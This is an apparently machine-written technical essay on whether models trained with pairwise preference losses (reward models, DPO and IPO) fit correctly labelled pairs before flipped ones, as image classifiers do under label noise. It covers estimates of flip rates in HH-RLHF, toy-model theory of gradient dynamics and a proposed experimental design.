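# Does the early-learning phenomenon hold for pairwise preference objectives?

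## Preference pairs, flipped labels and the three training objectives

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or another AI model pick the better one, and train the model towards the kind of answers that were picked. Some of these choices are wrong. Image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels tend to fit the correct labels first and the wrong ones later, a pattern called early learning. If preference training follows the same order, a developer could in principle stop before the model fits the wrong labels, and get most of the benefit of the data without most of its errors. Whether preference training follows this order depends partly on the loss function and partly on the kind of errors in the data.

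### One pair, recorded both ways

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the judge preferred (the chosen) and which they did not (the rejected). For example, a user discussing ideas for dates likes the suggestion of board games and asks what else the assistant would recommend. Response A lists dancing, a trip to the beach and a long hike. Response B claims expertise in board games and offers to design a custom one. Nearly everyone would pick A, so a clean pair has A as chosen and B as rejected. The flipped pair has the same prompt and responses but has B as chosen, and nothing in it shows that the label is wrong.

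The flipped version is the one that actually appears in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd workers compared chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, found it while relabelling a sample and classed it as a plain human mistake. A dataset's flip rate, ε, is the fraction of its pairs that are flipped in this way.

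### From Bradley-Terry to three losses

Most preference training rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

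A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, add one linear layer that outputs a single number, and minimize the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

A second stage then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from where it began.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is the objective of that second stage: maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart) between the trained model π and a frozen reference model π_ref. The best possible π has a closed form:

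π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Since Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry loss turns into a loss on the language model itself:

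−log σ( β log [π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] ).

The quantity β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of a response.

DPO still assumes that scores for single responses can stand in for preferences between pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues objected to that assumption in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the difference of the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplication by β. The DPO loss, −log σ(βh), keeps falling as h grows, whereas the IPO loss is smallest at h = 1/(2β) and rises beyond it.

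All three fit one template, a function f applied to a margin z. For a reward model, z is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. For DPO and IPO it is the same difference in implicit rewards, z = βh. Then

- reward models and DPO: f(z) = −log σ(z)
- IPO: f(z) = (z − 1/2)²

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses this form for its theory. Its version of IPO is the original multiplied by β², a constant that rescales the steps without changing the target.

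### What the reference model and β do

The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model that preference training starts from. The loss divides by its probabilities to measure change, so a response has positive implicit reward only if training has made it more likely. The parameter β sets how much margin a given change produces. At β = 0.1, IPO's target of z = 1/2 requires h = 5, so the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. At β = 0.5, a factor of about 2.7 is enough. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched over both values in *ROPO*, which proposes a form of preference training that tolerates flipped labels, and chose 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summarization.

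At the first step of DPO or IPO, the trained model is an exact copy of the reference model. Every ratio is therefore 1, its logarithm is 0, and the margin z is 0 on every pair, clean or flipped. This is true even if the starting model gives response A far more probability than B, because the subtraction removes the starting model's existing preference. Im and Li count a margin of zero as an error, so their accuracy curves start at 0%. Reward models don't necessarily start with zero margins, since a freshly initialized output layer generally produces small, arbitrary ones.

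### The same margins on a clean and a flipped pair

Gradient descent changes the margin of a pair in proportion to −f′(z), the pair's weight. The weight is σ(−z) for reward models and DPO, and 1 − 2z for IPO. Each step pushes the model towards the recorded label if the weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative.

| Margin z | Clean pair (A chosen) | Flipped pair (B chosen) | DPO or reward-model loss | Weight | IPO loss | Weight |
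|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no ranking yet | no ranking yet | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.25 | +1 |
| +2 | A above B, correct | B above A, error fitted | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.25 | −3 |
| −2 | B above A, wrong | A above B, correct despite the label | 2.127 | 0.881 | 6.25 | +5 |

The loss depends only on the margin z, so a clean pair and a flipped pair with the same margin have the same loss and the same gradient weight. At the first step, every pair has z = 0, so all the gradients are weighted equally. If the model still learns clean pairs first, the cause must be the directions of their gradients and how well these add up.

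Once the model has learned to rank responses correctly, clean and flipped pairs receive different weights. Suppose it ranks the better response ahead by 2 on every pair. Clean pairs then have a margin of +2 and flipped pairs a margin of −2, and DPO gives each flipped pair about 7.4 times the weight of each clean one. Liang and colleagues regard this as a defect of DPO, because the examples with the most influence are the ones whose labels are most doubtful given what the model has learned. Under IPO, a lead of 2 exceeds the clean pairs' target of 1/2, so clean and flipped pairs both push the lead down. At a lead of exactly 1/2, the clean pairs have no effect and only the flipped pairs push the lead down.

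In the simplest case, all pairs share the same features, so the model cannot tell them apart. The pulls from the correct and flipped pairs then balance when the better response leads by log((1 − ε)/ε) under DPO and by 1/2 − ε under IPO. With a quarter of the pairs flipped (ε = 0.25), these leads are 1.10 and 0.25. Both are positive, so the ranking stays correct. To fit the flipped pairs as well, the model would have to memorize them, using details particular to each.

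### Random flips, systematic flips and ambiguity

That calculation assumes random flips, which hit every pair with the same probability. Im and Li define their mislabelled datasets this way, and most experiments create noise this way because it takes one line of code. Random noise is simpler for preference pairs than for classification, where an image can have many wrong labels and errors may be more common in some classes than others. A pair has only one possible wrong label, and the order of its responses is arbitrary, so Liang and colleagues treat symmetric and class-dependent noise as equivalent here. They also prove that random flips change the preference probability at the optimum of the DPO loss from its true value P to P + (1 − 2P)ε. At ε = 0.25, a 90% preference shrinks to 70%, but it never crosses 50% as long as ε stays below one half.

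Systematic flips depend on the content of the pair or on the annotator, and they can outnumber correct labels in some parts of the dataset. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will flip the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The flip rate might be 20% over the whole dataset, even though it is 100% among those pairs. A model has no majority of correct labels to learn from there, and could learn the wrong rule as early and as easily as a right one. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding common labeler biases of this general sort by estimating how much each training pair affects the finished reward model. Experimenters can also introduce non-random flips deliberately. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) compares random swaps in HH-RLHF with swaps of only the pairs with the highest or the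 lowest margins.

A milder form of content-dependent noise comes from near ties. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulate a judge who prefers A with probability σ((r*(A) − r*(B))/γ), where r* is the true score and a larger γ makes the judge more erratic. Such a judge is more likely to be wrong when the two scores are close. They found that, at equal flip rates, this noise lowered the final win rate of DPO models about as much as purely random noise did. This result covers only the end of training, so the two kinds of noise could still have different effects earlier in training.

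When the choice between two responses is close enough, neither label is wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) gives an example in which a user wants help with a running routine and both responses only ask what kind. Competent judges would split on this pair, which makes it ambiguous. Serious cases can be ambiguous too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that on one factor, boundaries, expert raters of mental-health responses reached an intraclass correlation of 0.087, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

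### How many pairs are flipped

Papers on noisy preferences commonly cite a flip rate of 20% to 40%. Liang and colleagues repeat this range, and Gao and colleagues give the basis for it in a table of how often various judges disagree with some ground truth. Crowd workers disagree with it on 19% to 37% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. AI judges disagree with it on 15% to about 41% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and trained reward models on 21% to 37%. These are error rates of judges, not rates of flipped pairs in any particular dataset. For the reward models, the "ground truth" consists of human labels that also contain errors.

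Another common way to estimate the flip rate is to convert it from the rate of agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labelers. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the crowd workers' flip rate would be 37%. If both annotators err independently and equally often, the flip rate is just under 25% for the Anthropic data and about 16% for the OpenAI data. All these estimates assume that every pair has a right answer.

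For HH-RLHF, Im and Li cite more than 25%, and credit Wang's and Yeh's groups, which used different methods. Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs, with the option of calling both responses good or both bad. The majority preferred the rejected response in 25% of cases and found both responses bad in another 25%. With only 160 pairs, the first figure could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%. The annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46). When the team examined the pairs with low agreement, it attributed 2% to plain mislabelling and nearly all the rest to subjective questions, differing criteria and differing thresholds.

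Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the order of the data each time, and averaged the ten margins for every training pair. About 25% of the averages were negative, meaning that the models on average still scored the rejected response higher after training on the opposite label. The team also used GPT-4 to relabel the validation set. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins and on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. So negative margins do pick out wrong labels, though surely some hard, correctly labeled pairs as well. But using them to count flips assumes that reward models resist wrong labels during training, which is close to the claim being tested, because flipped pairs that the models had fit would not show up in the count.

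Newer datasets do not look much cleaner. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored four widely used collections (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer) with an independent reward model, which ranked the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The other 20% to 30% include flipped labels, near ties and mistakes by the reward model. Agreement was higher for pairs of computer programs, perhaps because syntax errors are easy to detect. Less direct evidence of label noise comes from *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, in which Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) added random flips to several datasets and found that the resulting reward models' confidence fell towards 50% sooner on HH-RLHF than on most of the others. They suspect that HH-RLHF's original labels are noisier, but they also found that it has many more pairs of similar responses, so ambiguity could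 account for part of the effect.

A flip rate of around 25% is therefore a reasonable working figure for HH-RLHF, though it includes an unknown share of ambiguous pairs. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, an experiment that flips a random 20% raises the total to 35%, not 45%, because some of the new flips correct old errors. A quarter of the pairs that the experimenter counts as clean are then wrong, and a quarter of those counted as flipped are right, so any measured gap between the two groups understates the real gap between correctly and incorrectly labeled pairs.

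## What early learning means, and how to test for it on pairs

The idea of early learning comes from image classification. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Standard networks still fitted more than 99% of the training labels, while their accuracy on new images stayed at about 10%, the level of guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The networks could therefore fit wrong labels, but the experiment didn't show at what point in training they do so when most labels are right.

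Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked accuracy during training. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, and then fell. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and fit the noise afterwards. They also trained 100 networks from different starting weights, each for one pass over the data. With real labels, many images were classified consistently correctly or consistently incorrectly across the networks. With random labels, images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly, as expected if there were few shared patterns to learn.

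In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and tracked its predictions on clean and mislabelled images separately. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later, it predicted their incorrect labels instead.

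They also proved that this can happen in a far simpler model, a linear classifier separating two clusters of points. At the start, the classifier predicts the true label for about 50% of the mislabelled points. By the end of the early phase, it does so for more than 99.99% of them, and with further training it fits every wrong label. The proof requires tight clusters and almost as many dimensions as data points. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the number of dimensions must exceed 75% of the number of points. With fewer dimensions, the classifier may be unable to memorize all the wrong labels.

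Others have since reproduced the basic pattern. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20% noise, and the network had memorized almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gives the most detailed timings, from small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 40% of labels wrong, the networks predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled images at epoch 5. Memorization began around epoch 12 and was half complete by epoch 20. Accuracy on new images peaked at 96.5% near epoch 5 and had dropped to 65.9% by epoch 200.

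### Three claims that can fail separately

These results bundle together three claims:

- **Clean first:** the model fits correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones.
- **True label first:** on mislabelled examples, the model initially predicts the true label.
- **Peak and decline:** accuracy against true labels on new examples rises, peaks and then falls.

Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition (add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113), and the networks fitted wrong answers faster than right ones. Liu and Lu argue that when every training step uses the whole dataset, as here, each example in the smaller, mislabelled group gets a stronger push. They expect the effect to weaken or vanish with small batches, which are the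 norm in preference training. The task probably matters too. These networks fit the training answers long before they find the rule for addition, so early on even the correct answers offer little pattern to learn.

Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because their network matched the wrong labels about as often as expected by chance. After one epoch with 5% noise, it matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and only 2.9% of the correct ones. A network that misclassifies 97% of images, and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong digits, would match about 10.8% of random wrong labels without memorizing anything. Baygorrea and Gomes measured this chance level in their own experiments and recommend correcting for it. By the second epoch, Liu and Lu's network matched 46.3% of the correct labels and 6.5% of the wrong ones, the latter again close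 to chance.

The true-label phase depends on the kind of noise. When Baygorrea and Gomes relabelled 40% of the images of each digit as the next digit up, the networks' predictions matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch. Nearly all of those matches were chance agreement. The networks had learned the error as a pattern before any memorization, so they predicted the next digit for some images whether or not they were mislabelled.

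Real annotation errors often have patterns of this sort. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found that networks fit human labelling errors on CIFAR-10 more easily than the same rate of synthetic errors, and attributed this to annotators mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images. *AlleNoise* (2024) reports a similar difference in text classification. *NoiseBench* (2024) reports the strongest result against early learning, in named-entity recognition, the task of marking names in text. Its models fitted simulated errors late in training but began fitting real errors immediately, with no separate early phase. Some of this fitting may be pattern learning rather than memorization, but stopping early would not have avoided the errors in either case.

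Accuracy on new examples does not always peak and then decline as a model memorizes wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models trained on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add and then memorized the wrong answers, yet they finished with near-perfect accuracy on new problems. Memorizing an error does not reduce accuracy on new problems if the model applies the error only to the example it came from. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that memorization leaves a lasting test error in a simple image model, but only for test images that reuse the random background patches of the training images.

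The decline makes early stopping attractive. If a model memorizes harmlessly, stopping before it does so gains nothing. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) and *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) both propose stopping rules for classifiers.

### The same claims on pairs

A pair has only two possible labels, so a model that disagrees with the recorded label on a flipped pair must agree with the true one, except in exact ties. If early learning occurs on pairs, agreement with the recorded labels of flipped pairs should therefore drop below 50% and later climb.

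Han and colleagues observed this signature in a two-class problem, the closest classification analogue to preference pairs. They trained an image classifier on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped at random. On the flipped images, the classifier's agreement with the recorded labels fell at first and then rose gradually to 100%.

A model can fit clean pairs faster than flipped pairs without producing this dip. If agreement with the given labels is 80% on clean pairs and 60% on flipped pairs, the model has fitted the clean pairs faster, but it already agrees with the wrong label on most flipped pairs. For DPO and IPO, the test also needs a rule for counting the zero margins at the first step. Counting each tie as half an agreement starts both groups at 50%, so any later drop on flipped pairs is visible.

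Having only two answers also gives a simple measure of memorization. Suppose the flips are random and the model ranks the better response first on a share a of all pairs, without having memorized any. Its agreement with the recorded labels is then a on clean pairs and 1 − a on flipped pairs, and the two add up to 100%. Now suppose it has also memorized a share m of the pairs in each group. The agreement rates become

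clean: m + (1 − m)a  
flipped: m + (1 − m)(1 − a)

and their sum is 1 + m. For example, agreement of 85% on clean pairs and 45% on flipped pairs adds up to 130%, so the model has memorized about 30% of the pairs. Flipped agreement is still below 50% at that point, and a curve for the flipped pairs alone would not reveal how far memorization had gone. If the model memorizes flipped pairs more readily than clean ones, the excess over 100% is a weighted average of the two shares.

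This measure works even on a dataset that already contains label errors, such as HH-RLHF. Reversing a label turns agreement into disagreement whether or not the original label was right, so the sum is still 100% without memorization. The flips have to be random, because a model that learns systematic flips as a pattern can push the sum above 100% without memorizing.

A given noise rate is also a much bigger problem for pairs than for ten-class images. If 40% of image labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, the true label is still over 13 times as common as any particular wrong one, but if 40% of pairs are flipped, correct labels are only 1.5 times as common as wrong ones. Baygorrea and Gomes found an early-learning phase even with 80% of digit labels wrong, because the true digit was still the most common label for each class. A model trained on preference pairs with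 80% flipped at random would learn the opposite preferences.

Testing for peak and decline requires new pairs with correct labels. If some validation labels were randomly flipped, measured accuracy would still peak at the same moment on average, but its rise and fall would be smaller. With a flip rate of 25%, a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 70% would appear as a fall from 65% to 60%. Win rate is based on the responses the model writes rather than on how it ranks two given ones. It can fall through overoptimization even when every label is correct, so a falling win rate does not by itself show that the model has memorized flipped pairs.

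### Three meanings of "fitted"

So far, a model has "fitted" a pair if it agrees with the recorded label. For DPO and IPO, there are at least three ways to make this precise:

- the margin z is positive, meaning that training has moved the model towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one
- the trained model gives the chosen response a higher likelihood than the rejected one
- the loss on the pair is low

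These can disagree. The table shows three invented pairs with β = 0.1, with the log-probability of the chosen response listed before that of the rejected response.

| Pair | Log-probabilities before training | Log-probabilities after training | Margin z | More likely response | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60, −50 | −62, −57 | +0.5 | rejected | 0.474 | 0 |
| 2 | −50, −60 | −53, −58 | −0.5 | chosen | 0.974 | 1 |
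| 3 | −50, −60 | −45, −85 | +3 | chosen | 0.049 | 6.25 |

On pair 1 the margin is positive and exactly at IPO's target, yet the rejected response is still about 148 times as likely as the chosen one. Both responses have become less likely since training began, and the margin is positive only because the rejected response's likelihood has fallen further. On pair 2 the model still favours the chosen response, but the margin is negative because it does so by less than it did at the start. On pair 3 both the margin and the likelihoods agree with the label. The DPO loss there is close to zero, but the IPO loss is 25 times its starting value of 0.25 because the margin has overshot its target.

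The choice of definition can create the appearance of early learning. Suppose the reference model already gives the better response a higher likelihood on 65% of pairs. By the likelihood definition, it has "fitted" 65% of the clean pairs and 35% of the flipped pairs before the first training step. This gap comes from earlier training and is not evidence about the order in which preference training fits the pairs. The margin avoids this problem because it starts at zero.

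Loss thresholds work for only some objectives. Han and colleagues show that, in their theoretical model, a loss threshold of log 2 (about 0.693) perfectly separates clean from mislabelled examples at the end of the early phase. For DPO and reward models, the loss is below this threshold exactly when the margin is positive, so the threshold carries over as a definition, though it may not separate the examples perfectly. IPO has no such equivalence, because its loss is below the starting value only for margins between 0 and 1. Even for classifiers, the separation is often poor in practice. Song and colleagues found that the losses of clean and mislabelled images overlapped heavily when each class had one typical wrong label, and when the labelling errors came from real-world data.

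The sign of the margin is therefore the best primary measure. It can be computed for all three objectives, whereas a reward model has no response likelihoods to compare. The likelihoods are still worth recording for DPO and IPO, because they are more directly related to what the model will write.

### What a single pass can show

These experiments trained image classifiers on every example many times. Zhang and colleagues noted that their network started to fit random labels only after several passes through the training set, and in Baygorrea and Gomes's main experiments memorization took about ten passes. Preference training often makes only one or a few passes.

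During the first pass through the data, a pair that the model has not yet reached is effectively held out, because the model can rank it only by what it has learned from other pairs. Training software commonly records accuracy on each batch just before updating on it, so the training curve from the first pass measures held-out accuracy. If the model is learning the true preferences, the curve for flipped pairs will fall below 50% and stay there. This would happen even if the model memorized each pair as soon as it trained on it, so the curve does not show lasting resistance to wrong labels.

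To look for memorization within a single pass, one can pause training halfway through and score all the flipped pairs with the same checkpoint. If the data is in random order, the pairs already visited and those still to come differ only in whether the model has trained on them. If the model agrees with the recorded labels more on the visited pairs, any excess beyond sampling error is memorization. The gap may well be small after one visit, and we could not tell from a small gap how many more visits the model needs to fit the flipped pairs.

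Near-duplicates make it harder to separate the effects of training on visited and unvisited pairs. Suppose a judge ranks four responses to one prompt, which yields six pairs, with each response appearing in three of them. If the judge wrongly ranks the worst response first, all three of its pairs are flipped. A model that trains on one of them may then get the other two wrong before reaching them, because they share a prompt and a response, even though it has seen no pair twice. To keep such related pairs from being split across the comparison, experimenters should put all pairs from a prompt in the same set, either training or validation, and should compare visited with unvisited prompts.

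### A decisive experiment

A convincing test needs pairs whose true labels are known, and the simplest way to get them is to let a fixed scoring model define which response is better. The model's preferences may be easier to learn than people's, so the test should also use a human-labelled dataset. There, the sum of the two agreement rates can measure memorization even though some of the original labels are wrong.

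The experimenter would flip a random 20% of the labels in one condition, a random 40% in another, and none in a control. A fourth condition would flip 20% systematically, for example by reversing labels only where the better response is the shorter one. The results from real annotation errors suggest that early learning is most likely to fail in this fourth condition. Reward-model training, DPO and IPO would all start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same pairs.

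A test on pairs could usefully copy Baygorrea and Gomes's use of separate random seeds. They used one seed to choose the mislabelled examples and another to set the starting weights and data order, and in one part of the study they ran every combination of three seeds of each kind. On preference pairs, this would make many pairs clean in some runs and flipped in others. One could then compare each of these pairs with its own flipped version, which rules out the possibility that the flipped pairs happened to be harder.

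Training should continue in small batches for ten epochs or more, until agreement with the recorded labels levels off. A constant learning rate is preferable, because decaying it to zero could stop memorization before it is well under way. The early phase may last only a fraction of the first epoch, so most checkpoints should fall there. At each checkpoint, the experimenter should score every training pair, not just the current batch, and save the pair's two reward scores or log-probabilities. All three definitions of "fitted" can then be applied to the saved values. Measuring accuracy on held-out prompts with true labels would show whether it peaks and then declines.

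It is best to fix the criteria in advance. With 2,000 flipped pairs, the standard error of an agreement rate near 50% is about 1.1 percentage points, so a fall to 45% would be clear evidence of a true-label phase. Under random flips, a later rise in the summed agreement rates to well above 100% would show memorization. To show a peak and decline, held-out accuracy would have to fall more than in the control runs, which may also get worse with long training.

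Some outcomes would count against early learning or its usefulness. If agreement rises above 50% on both clean and flipped pairs from the first steps, there is no true-label phase. If it falls on flipped pairs and never recovers, the model has learned the true preferences without memorizing the errors, so random flips would give a developer no reason to stop training early. Results could also differ among the three objectives. IPO stops rewarding a larger margin at 1/2, but a flipped pair counts as fitted once its margin is above zero, so the target alone does not prevent memorization.

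## Why clean pairs can be fitted first: the theory of the first steps

Since every pair has the same weight at the first step of DPO or IPO, training can favour clean pairs only if their gradients reinforce one another more than those of mislabelled pairs do. We can use a toy model to calculate when this happens and how long the advantage lasts.

### One shared feature and many private ones

This illustration uses N preference pairs, each described by how its better response differs from its worse one. Every difference contains a shared feature with strength a, such as the better response answering the question. Each difference also contains a private feature with strength b that occurs in no other pair, such as an unusual name. The model has one adjustable weight for the shared feature and one for each private feature, all starting at zero. A random fraction ε of the pairs are flipped.

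Each pair pushes the weights towards its recorded label. Clean pairs push the shared weight up and flipped pairs push it down, which leaves a net push of a(1 − 2ε). Only one pair pushes each private weight, and since the loss is an average over N pairs, that push is just b/N. Multiplying each push by the strength of the feature gives the effect on the margins, which at the first step grow in proportion to

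- clean pairs: a²(1 − 2ε) + b²/N
- flipped pairs: −a²(1 − 2ε) + b²/N

These rates hold for any loss in the common template f(z), because every pair starts with the same slope f′(0). That slope is twice as steep for IPO as for DPO, which changes the speed of both groups by the same factor. The rates are approximate for reward models, because their margins start near zero rather than exactly at zero.

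Clean pairs always move towards their recorded labels faster than flipped pairs do. Flipped pairs first move away from theirs only if a²(1 − 2ε) exceeds b²/N. With 10,000 pairs, a = 1, b = 10 and ε = 0.3, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.01, so clean margins grow at a rate of 0.41 and flipped margins shrink at 0.39. The private features contribute little here, even though they are ten times as strong as the shared one. With 100 pairs, clean margins grow at 1.4 and flipped margins at 0.6. The model still fits clean pairs faster, but it starts to fit flipped pairs immediately, so there is no true-label phase.

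The condition depends on how many pairs share the feature, which can be far fewer than the dataset contains. If n of the N pairs share it, the condition becomes n·a²(1 − 2ε) > b². For a preference that appears in only 20 pairs, at ε = 0.3, a private feature 2.9 times as strong as the shared one is enough to remove the true-label phase. A large dataset could therefore show early learning on common preferences and none on rare ones. If systematic flips outnumber the correct labels among the pairs that share a feature, they reverse the shared push.

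The idea behind this calculation predates preference training. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) proposed that gradient descent learns fastest in directions that many examples share. The sum of m gradients of equal length has m times the squared length of one gradient if they are all at right angles, and m² times if they all point the same way. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measured this agreement and found more of it among correctly labelled examples than mislabelled ones. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reached a similar conclusion using a different decomposition. It found that near the start of training, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels vanishes for examples with shuffled labels, because they share no features that match those labels.

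*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* gives a proof for a nonlinear network trained on a two-class problem with the same logistic loss as DPO. Each input has a signal patch and a patch of random noise. The proof requires the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio, which is N·a²/b² in the illustration, to be above some constant. It also requires enough dimensions that the noise patches barely overlap. In a simulation with 100 examples, 10% of them with flipped labels, N·a²/b² was 20. Accuracy on the flipped examples, measured against the recorded labels, fell to zero before it rose.

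### Why the advantage runs out

While the private weights are still small, the shared weight behaves as if all pairs had the same features, so its growth slows and it settles where the pulls of clean and flipped pairs balance. At ε = 0.3, the shared feature then gives the better response a lead of about 0.85 under DPO and 0.2 under IPO. Whatever the loss, each flipped pair pulls (1 − ε)/ε ≈ 2.33 times as hard as a clean pair at this balance, because there are fewer flipped pairs.

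*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives a more general form of the DPO value that also covers ambiguous pairs. It is log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a noisy judge records a given response as the better one. Suppose 90% of competent judges would choose response A and 30% of labels are then flipped at random. By the formula of Liang and colleagues, q is 0.66, so the lead settles at log(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. If all competent judges would choose A, it would settle at 0.85 with the same flip rate.

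There is some evidence of this balance in real networks. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) trained an image classifier with 10% of its labels wrong. Throughout the first 50 epochs, the mislabelled examples contributed nearly as much total gradient as all the clean examples together, although the network learned most of the wrong labels between epochs 10 and 30. Mislabelled examples can therefore contribute a large share of the gradient well before the network fits them.

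The balance applies only to the shared weight. Only the flipped pair itself affects its private weight, so that weight keeps growing, 2.33 times as fast as a clean pair's private weight. Eventually its effect on the pair exceeds that of the shared weight, and the model fits the wrong label. Liu and colleagues prove that the same sequence occurs in their linear classifier. Once the classifier lines up with the true direction, the gradient shifts towards perpendicular directions, and in high dimensions there are enough of these for the classifier to memorize every wrong label.

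### Where DPO and IPO part

The table extends the same illustration to the end of training. It gives margins measured against the recorded labels at ε = 0.3, assuming N·a²/b² is large enough for the shared weight to settle long before the private ones.

| Moment in training | DPO: clean | DPO: flipped | IPO: clean | IPO: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared feature has settled | +0.85 | −0.85 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
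| Flipped pairs reach zero | +1.30 | 0 | +0.29 | 0 |
| Very long training | grows without limit | grows without limit, 0.85 behind | +0.50 | +0.50 |

DPO margins keep rising, though more and more slowly, while IPO moves the margin of every pair, clean or flipped, to a target value. The target therefore limits how strongly the model favors the wrong response in a flipped pair, but doesn't prevent it from learning that preference.

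IPO may even fit the wrong preferences sooner than DPO. Its flipped pairs start climbing from −0.20, compared with −0.85 under DPO. If the learning rates make the first steps equally large, the flipped pairs reach zero about 4.5 times sooner under IPO. This is a prediction of a very simple model, and the ratio would change with the flip rate and the learning rates.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve the equations for a single pair exactly. With clean labels, the DPO margin grows like the logarithm of training time, and the IPO margin approaches its target exponentially. With random flips, both margins settle at the balance points above. They call this a phase transition for DPO, because any amount of noise stops the margin from growing without limit. For IPO, noise only lowers the target and leaves the speed unchanged.

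Their equations contain no private features, though, so every copy of the pair, flipped or not, depends on the same margin. The model therefore cannot memorize a flip. When a model can memorize flips, as in the illustration, DPO margins grow without limit even on noisy data. The finite limit thus describes a stage of training, which may be long or short, and not necessarily its end.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues measured margins as log-odds before multiplying by β, which was 0.1. Without noise, the margin in one DPO run reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while IPO's stayed near its target of 5. On three other datasets, IPO's margin finished at about 0, 8.5 and 1.1, so it was always small but often far from the target. When the team flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels, DPO's margin ended at 114, 97 and 64. The formula gives 29, 22 and 14. Multiplying these by 4.4, a factor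 fitted to the noise-free run, gives 130, 97 and 61, which are close to the measured margins.

Memorization could account for some of that factor, since private features also raise margins above the balance point, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The team also tried label smoothing, which assumes a fixed chance that each pair's label is wrong, so memorizing a pair cannot raise the margin that minimizes its loss. The observed margins were still 25 to 35 times the formula's value.

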